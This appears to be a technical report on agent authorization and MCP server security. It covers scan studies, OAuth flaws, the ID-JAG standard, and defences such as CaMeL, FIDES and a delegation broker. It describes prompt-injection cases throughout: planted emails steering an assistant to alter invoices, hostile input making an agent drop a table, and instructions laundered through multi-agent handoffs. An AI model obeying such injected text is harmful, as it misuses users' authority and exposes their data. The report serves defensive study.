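| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | Search engines for internet-connected systems, then an opening MCP request | 40.6% offered tools without authentication, 29.0% used fixed tokens or keys, and 30.5% used OAuth |
| Padilla, one scan in July | 464 live servers | Eleven public sources, then an opening MCP request | 106 (22.8%) exposed tools that needed no credential |
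| Padilla, closer tests | 414 servers from four scans | Test attacks on live servers | 91.8% lacked OAuth |
| Huang and colleagues | 6,137 server projects | Mainly automated code analysis | 46.4% had missing, cached or reused authorization |
| Ma and colleagues | 254 database servers | Comparison of setup instructions with code | 81.5% asked for more authority than their code appeared to need |

Padilla's 91.8% refers to servers without OAuth. Padilla calls these servers unauthenticated, but they may still require a fixed token or an API key. Some of the tokens Padilla found, however, were empty or predictable. The closer tests also left out servers that rejected every probe, so the tested sample was probably less secure than the full set of servers Padilla found.

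The 22.8% is a better measure of open access, but it's far below the 40.6% that Zhou and colleagues found. Part of the gap may come from what each scan counted. According to Padilla, Zhou and colleagues didn't call the tools. The Vibeish's *518 MCP Servers Scanned* describes servers that show their tools to anyone but refuse to run them without a key. Such a server could look open in one scan and closed in the other. The two scans also found different servers, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for all public servers.

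### When an open server is a flaw

A public server without authentication can be reasonable if it offers only public information, such as opening hours. It becomes a confused deputy only if it lets strangers use authority they don't have or read data they couldn't otherwise reach.

Zhou and colleagues looked more closely at a random sample of the open servers and found mostly tests and demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one server, which its owner had meant for internal use, let anyone query more than 5,000 of a company's customer records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

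Telnyx, a communications company, published an MCP server that accepted calls without a credential and forwarded them using its own stored API key and client secret, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81098* (2026). Anyone who could reach the server could therefore act with the authority of whoever had installed it.

Padilla also counted 687 tools on public servers that appeared to run shell commands and required no credential. Padilla identified them by their names and descriptions and sent only harmless test commands, so some may have run commands in disposable sandboxes. The 68 flaws that Padilla checked by hand and reported are stronger evidence. In one, a document search tool let a caller alter its database query.

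Another of those reports is less certain. Padilla concluded that a server could reach an internal address that provides cloud credentials, because a request to that address took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay could also mean the request timed out. The server's tool now accepts only approved addresses, which closes the route in either case.

Many public servers don't last long. Of the 464 that Padilla found on July 21, 193 were gone three days later. That suggests many were experiments or temporary copies, yet a count of servers gives each one the same weight as a company's main system. The servers that Padilla rated critical disappeared less often, with 9 of 41 gone in that time.

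### Logins with flaws of their own

Adding OAuth doesn't necessarily make a server safe. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. On 114 of them, anyone could register a client with any return address. On 72, the consent page didn't show where the authorization code would go. On 81, a client could skip the proof key or use a weaker form of it, which made a stolen code easier to redeem.

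Some of these flaws are more serious than others. Automatic registration is meant to let unfamiliar applications connect, and an attacker who registers one still needs a user to follow a link and approve it. A consent page that hides the return address makes that approval much easier to get. Zhou and colleagues found combinations of these flaws that could let an attacker take over an account, and their reports led to nine entries in the public catalogue of software flaws.

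The 119 servers are not typical of all servers with OAuth. Zhou and colleagues started with 2,428, kept the 1,118 that advertised automatic registration, and then removed duplicates and servers they couldn't test. They had to leave out 316 because of strict enterprise access controls, so the sample contains few of the servers that companies guard most carefully. The study also came out before July, when the MCP project deprecated this kind of registration.

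### What internet scans miss

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* explains that operators are generally supposed to run MCP servers locally or inside a trusted network. A scanner on the public internet can't reach those servers. Padilla notes that local servers may make up most MCP deployments.

Private servers could be safer than public ones because an attacker must first get into the network, but they could also be less safe because an owner who trusts the network may not require a login. The exposed customer database shows how quickly that trust can prove misplaced. An agent inside the network can also pass a stranger's instruction to a private server that the stranger can't connect to.

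Scans also reveal little about how companies combine their servers. The fictional company's records server requires a valid token, so a scan would count it as protected. The scan would not show that the assistant with that token also reads email from strangers and can write to tickets.

Some published software runs in private. Huang and colleagues looked for servers that obtain authorization once and then use it for every caller. One such server signs in to Slack with a powerful token when it starts. That may be harmless on a laptop where one application starts the server for one user, but it is dangerous if another program or person can call the server.

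The 46.4% includes many such local servers, so it isn't a rate of exploitable flaws. Huang and colleagues separately reviewed 87 popular MCP-related projects and found that eight, about 9%, had authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Huang and colleagues looked for a more serious outcome and chose their projects differently.

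Ma and colleagues measured excessive rights by sorting database operations into reading, changing data and administration, and comparing the rights listed in each server's setup instructions with the operations in its code. The instructions for 47 servers explicitly called for full administrative rights or something close to them, but 31 of those servers only read and inserted data. Of the 254 projects, 46 also had working database credentials in their public code.

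To show the consequence, Ma and colleagues gave administrative rights to a server meant only for reports. Hostile text in the input led the agent to delete a table of user data. The database accepted the command because the account was allowed to delete tables.

The 81.5% could overstate the real risk, because an administrator can ignore the instructions and create an account with fewer rights, and because a tool that runs whatever query the model writes may need rights that aren't visible in its code. It could also understate the risk, because the three classes are too broad to show when a server has permission to read every table but needs only one.

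Automated security scores deserve similar caution. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) cites a July study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of MCP servers as risky, but the researchers found those warnings unreliable. Schipper's own scanner put 63% of servers in its lowest risk band.

### Connectors that change after approval

A connector that a company has carefully reviewed may behave differently a month later. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 of 2,517 (37%) changed in some way.

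Antipov (2026) reported in the headline of a Russian news article, *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?*, that permissions had changed for a third of connectors, but the original study's figure of 37% also includes many other changes.

| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools in existing connectors | 1,686 tools |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 descriptions |
| Changes to the inputs a tool accepts | 664 tools |
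| Connectors that began to supply instructions to the model | 283 connectors |
| New OAuth scopes | 86 scopes |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools for writing | 21 connectors |
| Tools reclassified from read-only to writing | 12 tools |

Only 21 connectors, or 0.8%, went from read-only to being able to write. Slack, Brex and Dropbox account for 57 of the 86 new scopes, if PromptArmor counted them consistently. Dropbox's connector went from no listed scopes to eight, but it already had three tools that could write, so the earlier record may have been incomplete.

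Under OAuth, an application normally needs another approval for wider access, because it can't use a refresh token to obtain scopes the user never granted. But if the original approval already allowed writing, a new tool for deleting files can use it without asking again. Over the study period, Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24, and the number marked as destructive rose from none to four.

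A connector can also give the model new instructions without needing a new permission scope. During the study, ChatGPT introduced a field that lets a connector put text directly into the model's input. One connector, Aleph, used it to tell agents to submit feedback whenever a tool gave poor results. PromptArmor points out that this feedback could include sensitive data from the user's work. The field also gives attackers another way to do what tool poisoning does through tool descriptions.

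Some of the 37% may just be connectors that adopted the new field. The figure could also be too low for a full six weeks, because the sample probably includes many connectors that joined partway through. The two directories together grew from 1,442 connectors in early May to 2,468 at the end of June. PromptArmor has a reason to stress the total because it sells a service that monitors such changes, but the breakdown is still useful.

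A review can also miss where the data goes next. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* found that 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appeared to call a second AI service. According to Antipov, Anthropic warns that connected services process data on their own infrastructure and that Claude's settings for where data is processed don't apply to them. A company that has approved one AI vendor may therefore be sending data to several.

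### Attacks on decoy servers

Scans and code studies find weaknesses but don't show whether attackers look for them. Honeypots, decoy systems that record what intruders do, can show that. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports on decoys that ran LiteLLM, LangChain, Langflow and other AI software. Wiz, a cloud security company, had discovered the LiteLLM flaw that let callers in after a failed login check.

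Attackers exploited that flaw on the decoys by sending requests with a single-character token. They also exploited a different LiteLLM flaw in a feature for testing MCP servers. An administrator is supposed to enter the command that starts a server, and LiteLLM runs it to see whether the server responds. Attackers entered a command that installed a cryptocurrency miner and then gave a valid MCP reply, so the connection test appeared to succeed. They also returned the output of their commands in the description of a fake tool.

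Other intruders knew to read the LiteLLM gateway's master key, its most valuable credential, from the running program's memory, since it wasn't in a file on the disk. Some checked which models a gateway could reach, which would help them decide whether to steal its keys or use its models at the owner's expense. Both can be profitable. Techzine describes a marketplace that resold unauthorised access to more than 30 model providers.

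Wiz also reports prompt injection against agent software. The attackers couldn't see the agent's answer, so they apparently told it to run a command that would contact a server they controlled. When the decoy contacted that server, they knew the command had run. In successful intrusions, they went on to install a cryptocurrency miner.

This could be real-world evidence of prompt injection, which the breach record lacks, but Wiz didn't capture the prompts. It reconstructed their likely wording from the programs that ran on the decoys and from known techniques. An ordinary flaw that lets an outsider run commands might leave similar traces.

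Wiz gives no totals for attacks or attackers, so its report can't show how often a real server would be attacked. A decoy is also easy to reach by design. Still, other evidence suggests the search for such systems is broad. In *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, Santander Pelaez (2026) found probes for MCP servers and assistant credentials in 14 days of logs from one small, unremarkable web host.

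At least one attack of this kind has reached a real system, not a decoy. Microsoft (2026) investigated a compromised LiteLLM gateway and concluded that the attacker probably got in through its exposed interface. Microsoft notes that such a gateway may have access to model keys, database credentials and customers' policy data, so an intruder who can run commands there may be able to get credentials for several other platforms.

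## Can identity standards carry a user's authority between companies?

In the token exchange for Maria's invoice correction, every party accepted tokens from one authorization server. In practice, the mail, records and billing vendors would probably each run their own. But a company's employees often sign in to all their business applications through a single identity provider, so the vendors already rely on that provider to identify Maria. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG) extends this arrangement from sign-in to API access. A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a signed set of claims.

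Okta and other vendors call the pattern Cross App Access. MCP adopted it as an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which became stable on June 18, 2026 (Carleton, 2026, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*).

### The exchange, message by message

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) defines the messages. Suppose Maria needs a customer's record and the records vendor supports the grant.

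1. Maria signs in to the assistant through the company's identity provider. The assistant receives an identity assertion, a signed statement of who she is, with the assistant as its audience.
2. The assistant sends the assertion back to the identity provider and asks for access to the records vendor's API, with the scopes it wants.
3. The identity provider checks that it issued the assertion to this application, then applies the policy that the company's administrators have set. If the policy allows the connection, it returns a second signed statement, the ID-JAG, which names Maria, the assistant, the permitted scopes and the records vendor's authorization server.
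4. The assistant presents the ID-JAG to that authorization server and proves its own identity with a credential it has registered there.
5. The records vendor's authorization server checks the signature, audience, application and expiry. It finds Maria's account, applies the vendor's own policy and issues an access token.
6. The assistant calls the records server with that token.

In an ordinary grant, Maria would approve the connection on a page run by the records vendor, and the identity provider would have no record of it. Here her employer approves it in step 3, and the vendor can still refuse in step 5. Either can also narrow the request. If the assistant asks to read, correct and delete records, the employer's policy might remove deletion and the vendor's might remove correction, so the token permits only reading. Even then, the vendor can check Maria's rights on every call, as Notion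 does.

The ID-JAG lasts five minutes in the draft's sample response. The vendor should not issue a refresh token with the access token, so the assistant has to return to the identity provider regularly. The company's current policy applies each time.

WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA and your MCP server needs a new grant* (2026) points out that consent pages also used to collect information, such as which account and workspace the user wanted. The vendor now has to infer this from the claims, and a mistake can let in the wrong person. Anthropic's guide for server developers lists nine checks, the first of which is to compare the issuer's whole web address with the one registered for that customer. Anthropic can also issue assertions itself, under addresses that differ only in the last part of the path, so a server that checked only the beginning of the address would admit other customers'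 users.

Email addresses need similar care. Anyone who runs an identity provider can put any address in an assertion, so a vendor that trusted the address alone would repeat ServiceNow's mistake.

### Who supports it

Anthropic made the feature generally available in its Claude products on August 24, 2026, according to WorkOS. In early November, Anthropic's help pages listed one supported identity provider, Okta, and ten connectors, including Slack, Notion and Atlassian. Those ten are about 1% of the servers in Anthropic's directory but probably account for a much larger share of business use. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, has offered the feature in preview since June.

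The choice of identity providers is growing. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* describes support for this kind of authorization in Keycloak, an open-source identity provider. In November, Okta began accepting employees and agents from other providers, including Ping, Descope and Oracle, according to FinWave Japan's *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」で他社IdPの標準対応を本日から提供* (2026).

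The underlying specification is not yet a standard. In *Call for adoption* (2025), the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, asked its members whether to adopt it, and the OAuth working group did. Parecki and colleagues published version 04 in May 2026, and it expires on November 22 because IETF drafts last six months at most. The MCP extension is stable, but the draft it depends on can still change. Version 04 added a new way to identify users for companies with an older sign-in system, after Parecki (2026) heard from developers who were building it.

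### What a stolen token is still worth

The new exchange changes how the assistant gets its access token, but not necessarily the type of token. Anthropic tells developers that their MCP servers will receive the same kind of bearer token as before, so a thief could still use a copied token, as Drift's attacker did.

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties a token to a cryptographic key. The assistant creates a key pair and keeps the private key. When it requests a token, it sends a short proof signed with that key, and the authorization server records a fingerprint of the public key in the token. The assistant then signs a new proof for every API call, covering the request's method and address, which a thief who has only the token can't do.

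Parecki and colleagues make this optional. If the assistant sends a valid proof in step 2, the identity provider must bind the ID-JAG to the key, and the records vendor must then refuse the ID-JAG if it arrives without a matching proof. But the vendor may still issue an unbound access token, which leaves the last step unprotected. A separate draft, *OAuth 2.0 JWT Authorization Grant with DPoP Binding* (Parecki, 2026), defines a grant that produces a bound access token.

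Mutual TLS does much the same with certificates. On an ordinary encrypted connection, only the server presents a certificate. With mutual TLS the client presents one too, and the authorization server ties the token to that certificate. A gateway between client and server complicates this, because it usually ends the client's encrypted connection and opens its own to the server, which then can't check the client's certificate directly.

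Neither method identifies the program that holds the key. SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, gives a running program a name and a short-lived certificate or token to prove it. A service on the same machine first checks what the program is, for example by its container and its cloud account, so developers don't have to store a permanent secret with it. If the authorization server accepts this identity, the assistant could use it instead of its client secret. Descope, which sells identity software, cites 2026 research by another vendor, Gravitee, in which only 22% of teams treated agents as independent identities and most relied on shared API keys.

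| What the thief has | What the thief can do | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary access token for the records server | Anything the token permits there, from any machine | Expiry or revocation |
| An ID-JAG | Obtain an access token, but only with the assistant's own credential at the records vendor | Expiry within minutes, or first use if the vendor enforces that |
| A token bound by DPoP or mutual TLS, without the key | Nothing at a server that checks the binding | Not applicable |
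| A bound token and its key | The same as with an ordinary token | Expiry or revocation |
| A SPIFFE certificate and its key | Pose as the assistant, but not as Maria without a token of hers | Expiry, typically within hours |
| The identity provider's refresh token for Maria, with the assistant's credentials | Obtain ID-JAGs for every service the policy lets Maria reach through the assistant, if the provider accepts refresh tokens for this | Revocation at the identity provider, or expiry |

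The last row is a drawback of the design. Previously, a refresh token stolen from the assistant gave access to one service, but under this design a stolen token can give access to all of them. In one of the draft's examples, such a token lasts 14 days. However, the company can cancel it in one place without asking each vendor.

Key binding works best when the token and the key are in different places. The Mittwald attacker read customers' session tokens on the server, and the tokens would probably have been useless if they had required keys that never left the customers' machines. Key binding would have helped less against Drift's attacker if Drift had kept the keys in the same cloud account as the tokens. An intruder who can run code inside the assistant doesn't need to copy the key, because the assistant will sign the intruder's requests.

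Interest in stronger tokens may depend on another large token theft. In a talk summarised by Arcade, which sells agent software, Parecki and Carleton discussed predictions for the coming year, including tokens bound to keys, workload identity for agents, and a token theft serious enough to force their adoption.

### A second handoff

An ID-JAG carries a user's authority from one company to only one other. Suppose the billing vendor accepts the company's identity provider, so the billing agent receives a token for Maria. The agent then has to correct the invoice in the ledger, which is on a third company's platform. The draft forbids reusing the first ID-JAG there. The agent needs a new one from an identity provider that the ledger's operator trusts for sign-in, and that operator may not know of Maria or her employer.

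The ID-JAG draft is a special case of the method described in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Schwenkschuster, 2026). A program asks the authorization server in its own trust domain (the area where one organisation's identities and rules apply) for a signed grant, then exchanges that grant for a token at the next domain's authorization server. The same steps repeat at every further boundary. With this method, the ledger's operator would have to trust the billing vendor's authorization server instead of the company's identity provider.

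This leaves each pair of companies to agree on what the grant means. They have to decide which account, if any, corresponds to Maria, and whether the billing vendor may vouch for another company's employee. Atlassian found matching users difficult even with a single crossing, because an outside identifier may be an email address, an internal number or something else. Atlassian requires a verified identity claim in every ID-JAG.

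FinWave Japan describes a more favourable case, in which a company that uses Okta buys a firm with a different identity provider. The parent sets up trust between the two systems, copies the firm's users into Okta and registers its agents. Okta can then exchange an agent's outside token for a short-lived, narrowly scoped one, and log both the employee and the agent. But one owner controls both companies here, and the billing vendor has less reason to copy its customers' employee lists into the ledger.

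The draft also doesn't settle how to identify the agent. An ID-JAG identifies the client application, which may run many agents. It can also identify an actor, but Parecki and colleagues leave the rules for checking the actor to future extensions. They warn that the user and actor tokens can be mismatched, as in basic token exchange.

### Withdrawing access everywhere

If Maria leaves the company and an administrator removes her from the identity provider, the provider stops issuing ID-JAGs for her. Access tokens that other companies have already issued for her stay valid, because the draft defines no message for cancelling them.

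If an ID-JAG lasts *g* and an access token lasts *a*, the assistant could receive an ID-JAG just before noon, redeem it just before it expires, and use the resulting token for its full lifetime. Maria's access can therefore last up to

*g* + *a*

after her removal. The sample messages in the draft use five minutes and 24 hours, so she could keep access until 12:05 the next day. With one-minute assertions and one-hour tokens, it would end by 13:01.

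The delays add up in a chain if each authorization server accepts a token that is still valid as the basis for the next grant, without asking the original identity provider. After *n* crossings, the total can reach *n*(*g* + *a*), where *g* is the grant lifetime and *a* is the token lifetime. With five-minute grants and one-hour tokens, two crossings allow a delay of up to 130 minutes. Servers can prevent the total from growing by never letting a new token outlast the old one.

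Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* says short token lifetimes are practical under this system because the assistant renews its tokens without bothering the employee. That is an advantage over consent pages. But each vendor sets the lifetime of its own access tokens, so the company has to ask each one how long they last. A vendor that checks Maria's account on every request can cut off her access before her token expires, provided someone also closes her account there.

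Faster cancellation requires the identity provider to notify every vendor. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard for these notices, which can report that a session has ended or a credential has changed. It works only if the vendor has subscribed and acts on the notice. FinWave Japan describes Okta's emergency switch for agents as stopping them from gaining new access to protected resources, but not as ending the access they already have.

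A breach at a vendor like Drift creates the reverse problem, because one compromised application affects hundreds of companies. Each company could block the application at its own identity provider, but only after learning of the breach. Salesforce could have acted for all of them at once by refusing Drift's client credential, much as it did when it revoked Drift's tokens.

### Consent by the company

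Advocates of the extension argue that an employee's consent was never worth much. According to Arcade's summary of the talk, an employee who lets an application read work email is agreeing to share data on the company's behalf. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that people who face constant prompts start approving them blindly. Vercel's breach, in which an employee had granted an outside product "Allow All" permissions, illustrates both problems.

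Central approval gives security staff a list of connections and one place to withdraw them. It also connects people who might never have asked. At the payments company Ramp, which has 2,000 employees, new employees find their tools connected when they first log in to Claude. More connections also create more paths for data. An agent that can both read and write to three services has nine possible paths, counting those that return to the same service, and one with ten services has 100. Administrators can reduce the number by limiting each connector to certain roles and scopes, but the convenience that sells the feature encourages them to allow more connections.

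The public evidence for these benefits is mostly statements by vendors and their early customers. These statements describe easier onboarding, but none includes data on whether fewer accounts or records were lost.

#### Permitted calls that nobody wanted

Obot's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization Shows MCP Is Growing Up* describes the extension as determining only whether a given user can access a given MCP server. The extension doesn't check whether Maria wanted a particular call, so a call prompted by the outsider's email would still pass every check in the exchange.

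The draft offers a partial remedy by letting an application request structured permissions that name particular actions and locations, such as reading messages in one set of channels. The identity provider can remove some of these permissions. Narrower grants leave a hijacked assistant with less to misuse. However, the assistant itself writes the request, and a policy set in advance can't reflect which customer Maria had in mind.

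#### A more valuable target

An attacker who controls the identity provider can approve new connections and issue ID-JAGs for any employee, with no consent page to alert anyone, although such an attacker could already sign in to the same applications as that employee. The attacker also needs an application credential, because the records vendor won't redeem an ID-JAG for a client that can't authenticate. This is less of an obstacle if the vendor accepts any application that publishes a document about itself, because the attacker can publish one too.

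Anthropic's own assertions, which were in beta in late November, let a company use the feature without an identity provider that supports it. This shifts some of this risk to the agent's operator, which then also vouches for the user. A break-in at that company could compromise both the request and the approval.

#### Agents that employees connect themselves

An employee can still sign up for an outside agent with a work account or paste an API key into a program on a laptop. The company's identity provider may have no part in that connection beyond the sign-in. In November, Microsoft (2026) warned that uncontrolled growth in agents could become "shadow IT", meaning technology that employees use without approval.

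Even within Claude, employees can add personal connectors alongside the managed ones. Anthropic says administrators can require a connector to connect only through the identity provider, which keeps personal accounts out of work tools. Carleton similarly says that employees can't pick the wrong account if there is no page for choosing one. Both measures govern connectors inside a managed product. To stop an outside agent, the company has to block it at the platform that holds the data, for instance by allowing only approved applications to access its mail accounts.

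The default behaviour can also let an employee bypass a refusal. If a connector allows both methods, Claude tries the identity provider first and, if that fails, asks the employee to sign in individually. Anthropic says this avoids lockouts during a fault at the identity provider. Unless the product treats a refusal differently from a fault, an employee whom the policy excludes could approve the connection personally. To enforce the policy, companies have to turn off individual sign-in, but connections then can't renew during an identity provider outage.

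### The support assistant's boundaries

The table assumes that the fictional company registers its assistant with the identity provider and each vendor, and that every vendor supports the grant, though few vendors did in late 2026.

| Boundary | What would improve | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Employee and assistant | Nothing, since the exchange relies on the existing sign-in | Whoever takes over Maria's session also gets her connections |
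| Assistant and cloud | SPIFFE could replace some stored keys | The cloud operator still controls the machines |
| Assistant, gateway and model | SPIFFE could identify the assistant to the gateway | The model vendor may still require an ordinary key |
| Assistant and mail platform | The company approves and withdraws access centrally | Strangers' messages still reach the model |
| Assistant and customer records | The same | Tool descriptions and results still reach the model |
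| Assistant and ticket system | A token for Maria replaces the assistant's own, so the log names her | A ticket can still contain another customer's data |
| Assistant and billing agent | The vendor can verify Maria's identity, which until now was only a name in a message | The billing agent's next handoff, to the ledger, needs a separate agreement |

Identity standards would help most at the billing boundary, because a stranger could no longer pose as Maria by typing her name. But if a planted email made the assistant request a change of address, the billing vendor would receive the request with proof of Maria's authority. An investigator who relied on the vendor's log alone would conclude that she had asked for the change.

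## What limits the damage once an agent has been hijacked?

Stronger identity checks don't stop a planted email that gets past the model, and more resistant models help only partly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in programming environments. Attack success rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The last figure is below the 99% expected if attempts were independent, but it is still far too high for an agent that can change invoices.

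Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, propose that an agent should be unable to exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it, even if an attacker controls everything its model writes. Under their standard, nobody should be able to use the agent's credentials from another program, and its actions should leave a record that leads back to the person who granted the authority.

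### Four threats and eight requirements

The paper considers four threats:

- **Confused deputy:** injected text makes an agent misuse authority it legitimately holds.
- **Token theft:** an attacker copies a token and uses it from somewhere else.
- **Privilege escalation:** injected text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions its task doesn't need.
- **Compromised sub-agent:** an attacker takes over an agent that received part of a task along with too much authority.

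Dantuluri and Sundi derive eight requirements from these and check whether three agent frameworks and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorization rules meet each one by default.

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof that links each handoff to a person's grant | No | Partly |
| Attenuation at each handoff | No | No |
| Credentials bound to their holder | No | Partly |
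| Short-lived credentials | No | Yes |
| Automatic replacement of keys and secrets | No | Partly |
| Revocation that promptly reaches the points where access is checked | No | Partly |
| A tamper-evident record of every privileged action | No | No |
| Access decisions made outside the model | No | Partly |

Dantuluri and Sundi rate LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and MCP as vulnerable to every threat, except that MCP partly protects against token theft because each token names one server. Their evidence is strongest for LangGraph, where they ran a real application with a script in place of the model and its out-of-scope tool calls went through. They only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and they read the specification for MCP.

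The MCP ratings are the least certain. In a second table, which compares identity standards, the paper rates MCP's key replacement and revocation as absent and its audit record as partial, but the first table has these two ratings the other way round. The frameworks' makers don't claim to provide authorization, so the frameworks' results show what a developer still has to add.

### A broker between agents and tools

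Dantuluri and Sundi built a small program, called a broker, to meet the requirements. For Maria's invoice correction, it would work like this:

1. The assistant and the billing agent each prove their identity to the broker as running programs.
2. Maria's sign-in becomes the original grant of authority.
3. When the assistant hands over the task, the broker issues a token for the billing agent. The token is short-lived, bound to that agent and limited to its part of the task.
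4. The billing agent sends each tool call through the broker, which checks the token's signature, holder, limits and revocation status. No model takes part in the decision.
5. The broker logs the chain of delegation. If someone revokes a token, the tokens derived from it stop working too.

The broker blocked all four threats in the test, while a deliberately unprotected system blocked none. The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model call takes.

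In 2,000 randomly generated handoffs in a simulated company with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could perform all of them with an ordinary shared token, but an average of 1.5 with the broker. The 1.5 is the average size of the tasks in the simulation, so the more useful finding is that this number doesn't grow when the company adds more tools.

Dantuluri and Sundi did not test the broker with a live model, and they have not connected it to any of the frameworks. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code. The design also depends on the identity check in the first step. When the test attacker could present the victim program's identity, a stolen token worked, as any holder-bound token would if the thief also had its key.

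### Misuse within the task

Suppose an email says that a customer's invoice address has changed, and Maria asks the assistant to update it. The broker issues a token that permits one action, changing this customer's address. If an attacker wrote the email, the new address belongs to the attacker, but the broker still allows the call because it is within the token's limits.

Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocks confused deputies, but such a check can do so only when the misuse goes beyond the delegated task. Composition closure, which prohibits certain combinations of actions, wouldn't help either, because the attacker needs only one action. The grant could name the correct address in advance, but someone would then have to get it from a source other than the email.

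Someone also has to set the limits. The tasks in the simulation already had precise boundaries, but Maria might just ask the assistant to sort out a complaint. If an attacker has hijacked the assistant before it turns that request into a list of permissions, it can delegate any permission it has been granted.

Dantuluri and Sundi describe their broker as a complement to defences that track where data came from. Such defences can treat an address found in an email differently from one that Maria typed, even if the token permits both.

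### CaMeL: plan first, read later

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, splits the agent's work between two models. A privileged model plans the task without reading outside text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how a program called an interpreter carries out the plan and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers.

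Suppose Maria asks the assistant to find today's email complaining about a missing invoice and send a copy of the invoice to the address in the email. An attacker wrote the email, which names a real customer and also tells the assistant to have the billing agent change that customer's details.

1. The privileged model receives Maria's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the customer's name and reply address, looks up the invoice and sends it.
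2. The interpreter fetches the email and stores it in a variable, tagged as coming from an outsider. The privileged model never reads it.
3. The quarantined model extracts the name and the attacker's address. Both values keep the outsider tag.
4. The interpreter looks up the invoice. Its tag lists the customer and the company's staff as permitted readers.
5. Before the invoice goes out, a policy compares its permitted readers with the recipient. The attacker isn't on the list, so the interpreter refuses the call.

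The attempt to change the customer's details fails earlier, because the program contains no call to the billing agent and the email can't add one. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a similar case, in which injected text changes a recipient and CaMeL blocks the transfer.

CaMeL guards the boundary between outside content and the model that chooses actions. Narisetty and colleagues report that, with OpenAI's o3, it completed 77% of AgentDojo benchmark tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. It used almost three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process).

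An attacker can still influence the content of an answer. If Maria had asked for a summary, planted text could have made the quarantined model write a false one. The privileged model also reads tool descriptions, which CaMeL assumes are trustworthy, so a poisoned description from an MCP server could change the plan.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system with a more flexible planner. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. A summary of several documents may go only to people who may read all of them, as in Liu's rule for remembered conversations.

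FIDES hides untrusted tool results in variables, as CaMeL does, but its planner can choose to read one. The conversation then becomes untrusted, and a policy blocks consequential actions from that point on. A separate policy allows data to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The planner can also ask a quarantined model a narrow question, such as whether an email requests a meeting, and receive only yes or no. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer but can't use it to pass an instruction to the planner.

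With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues counted 152 genuine successful injections against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. With this protection, however, FIDES completed 59% of office tasks, compared with 75% for the ordinary agent without policies, and 52.5% of banking tasks, compared with 98.8%.

Many of the banking failures were by design, because the tasks required the agent to read a file and act on its contents, which the policy forbids. The support assistant has the same problem, since a real customer's emailed change of address gets the same label as an attacker's.

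FIDES also doesn't block indirect leaks. If the agent calls one tool when a secret value is high and another when it is low, an observer can learn something about the value from the choice of tool. Labels can also be wrong, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted.

### Two protected agents can still fail together

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed that CaMeL's protection can disappear at a handoff. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider.

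The database agent and the coordinating agent kept to their plans. The coordinator then put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to a notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a plan that included emailing the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that any hierarchy of two or more such agents with an untrusted tool is vulnerable to it for some request, as long as the agents can pass tool results to one another.

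Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data to the receiving agent separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model can't read the data. Data keeps its tags when it moves between agents.

They tested it on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that splits each task among several agents. Each cell gives the results without CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent, and with multi-CaMeL.

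| Model | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0% / 0% | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% / 0% / 0% | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0% | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0% | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% |

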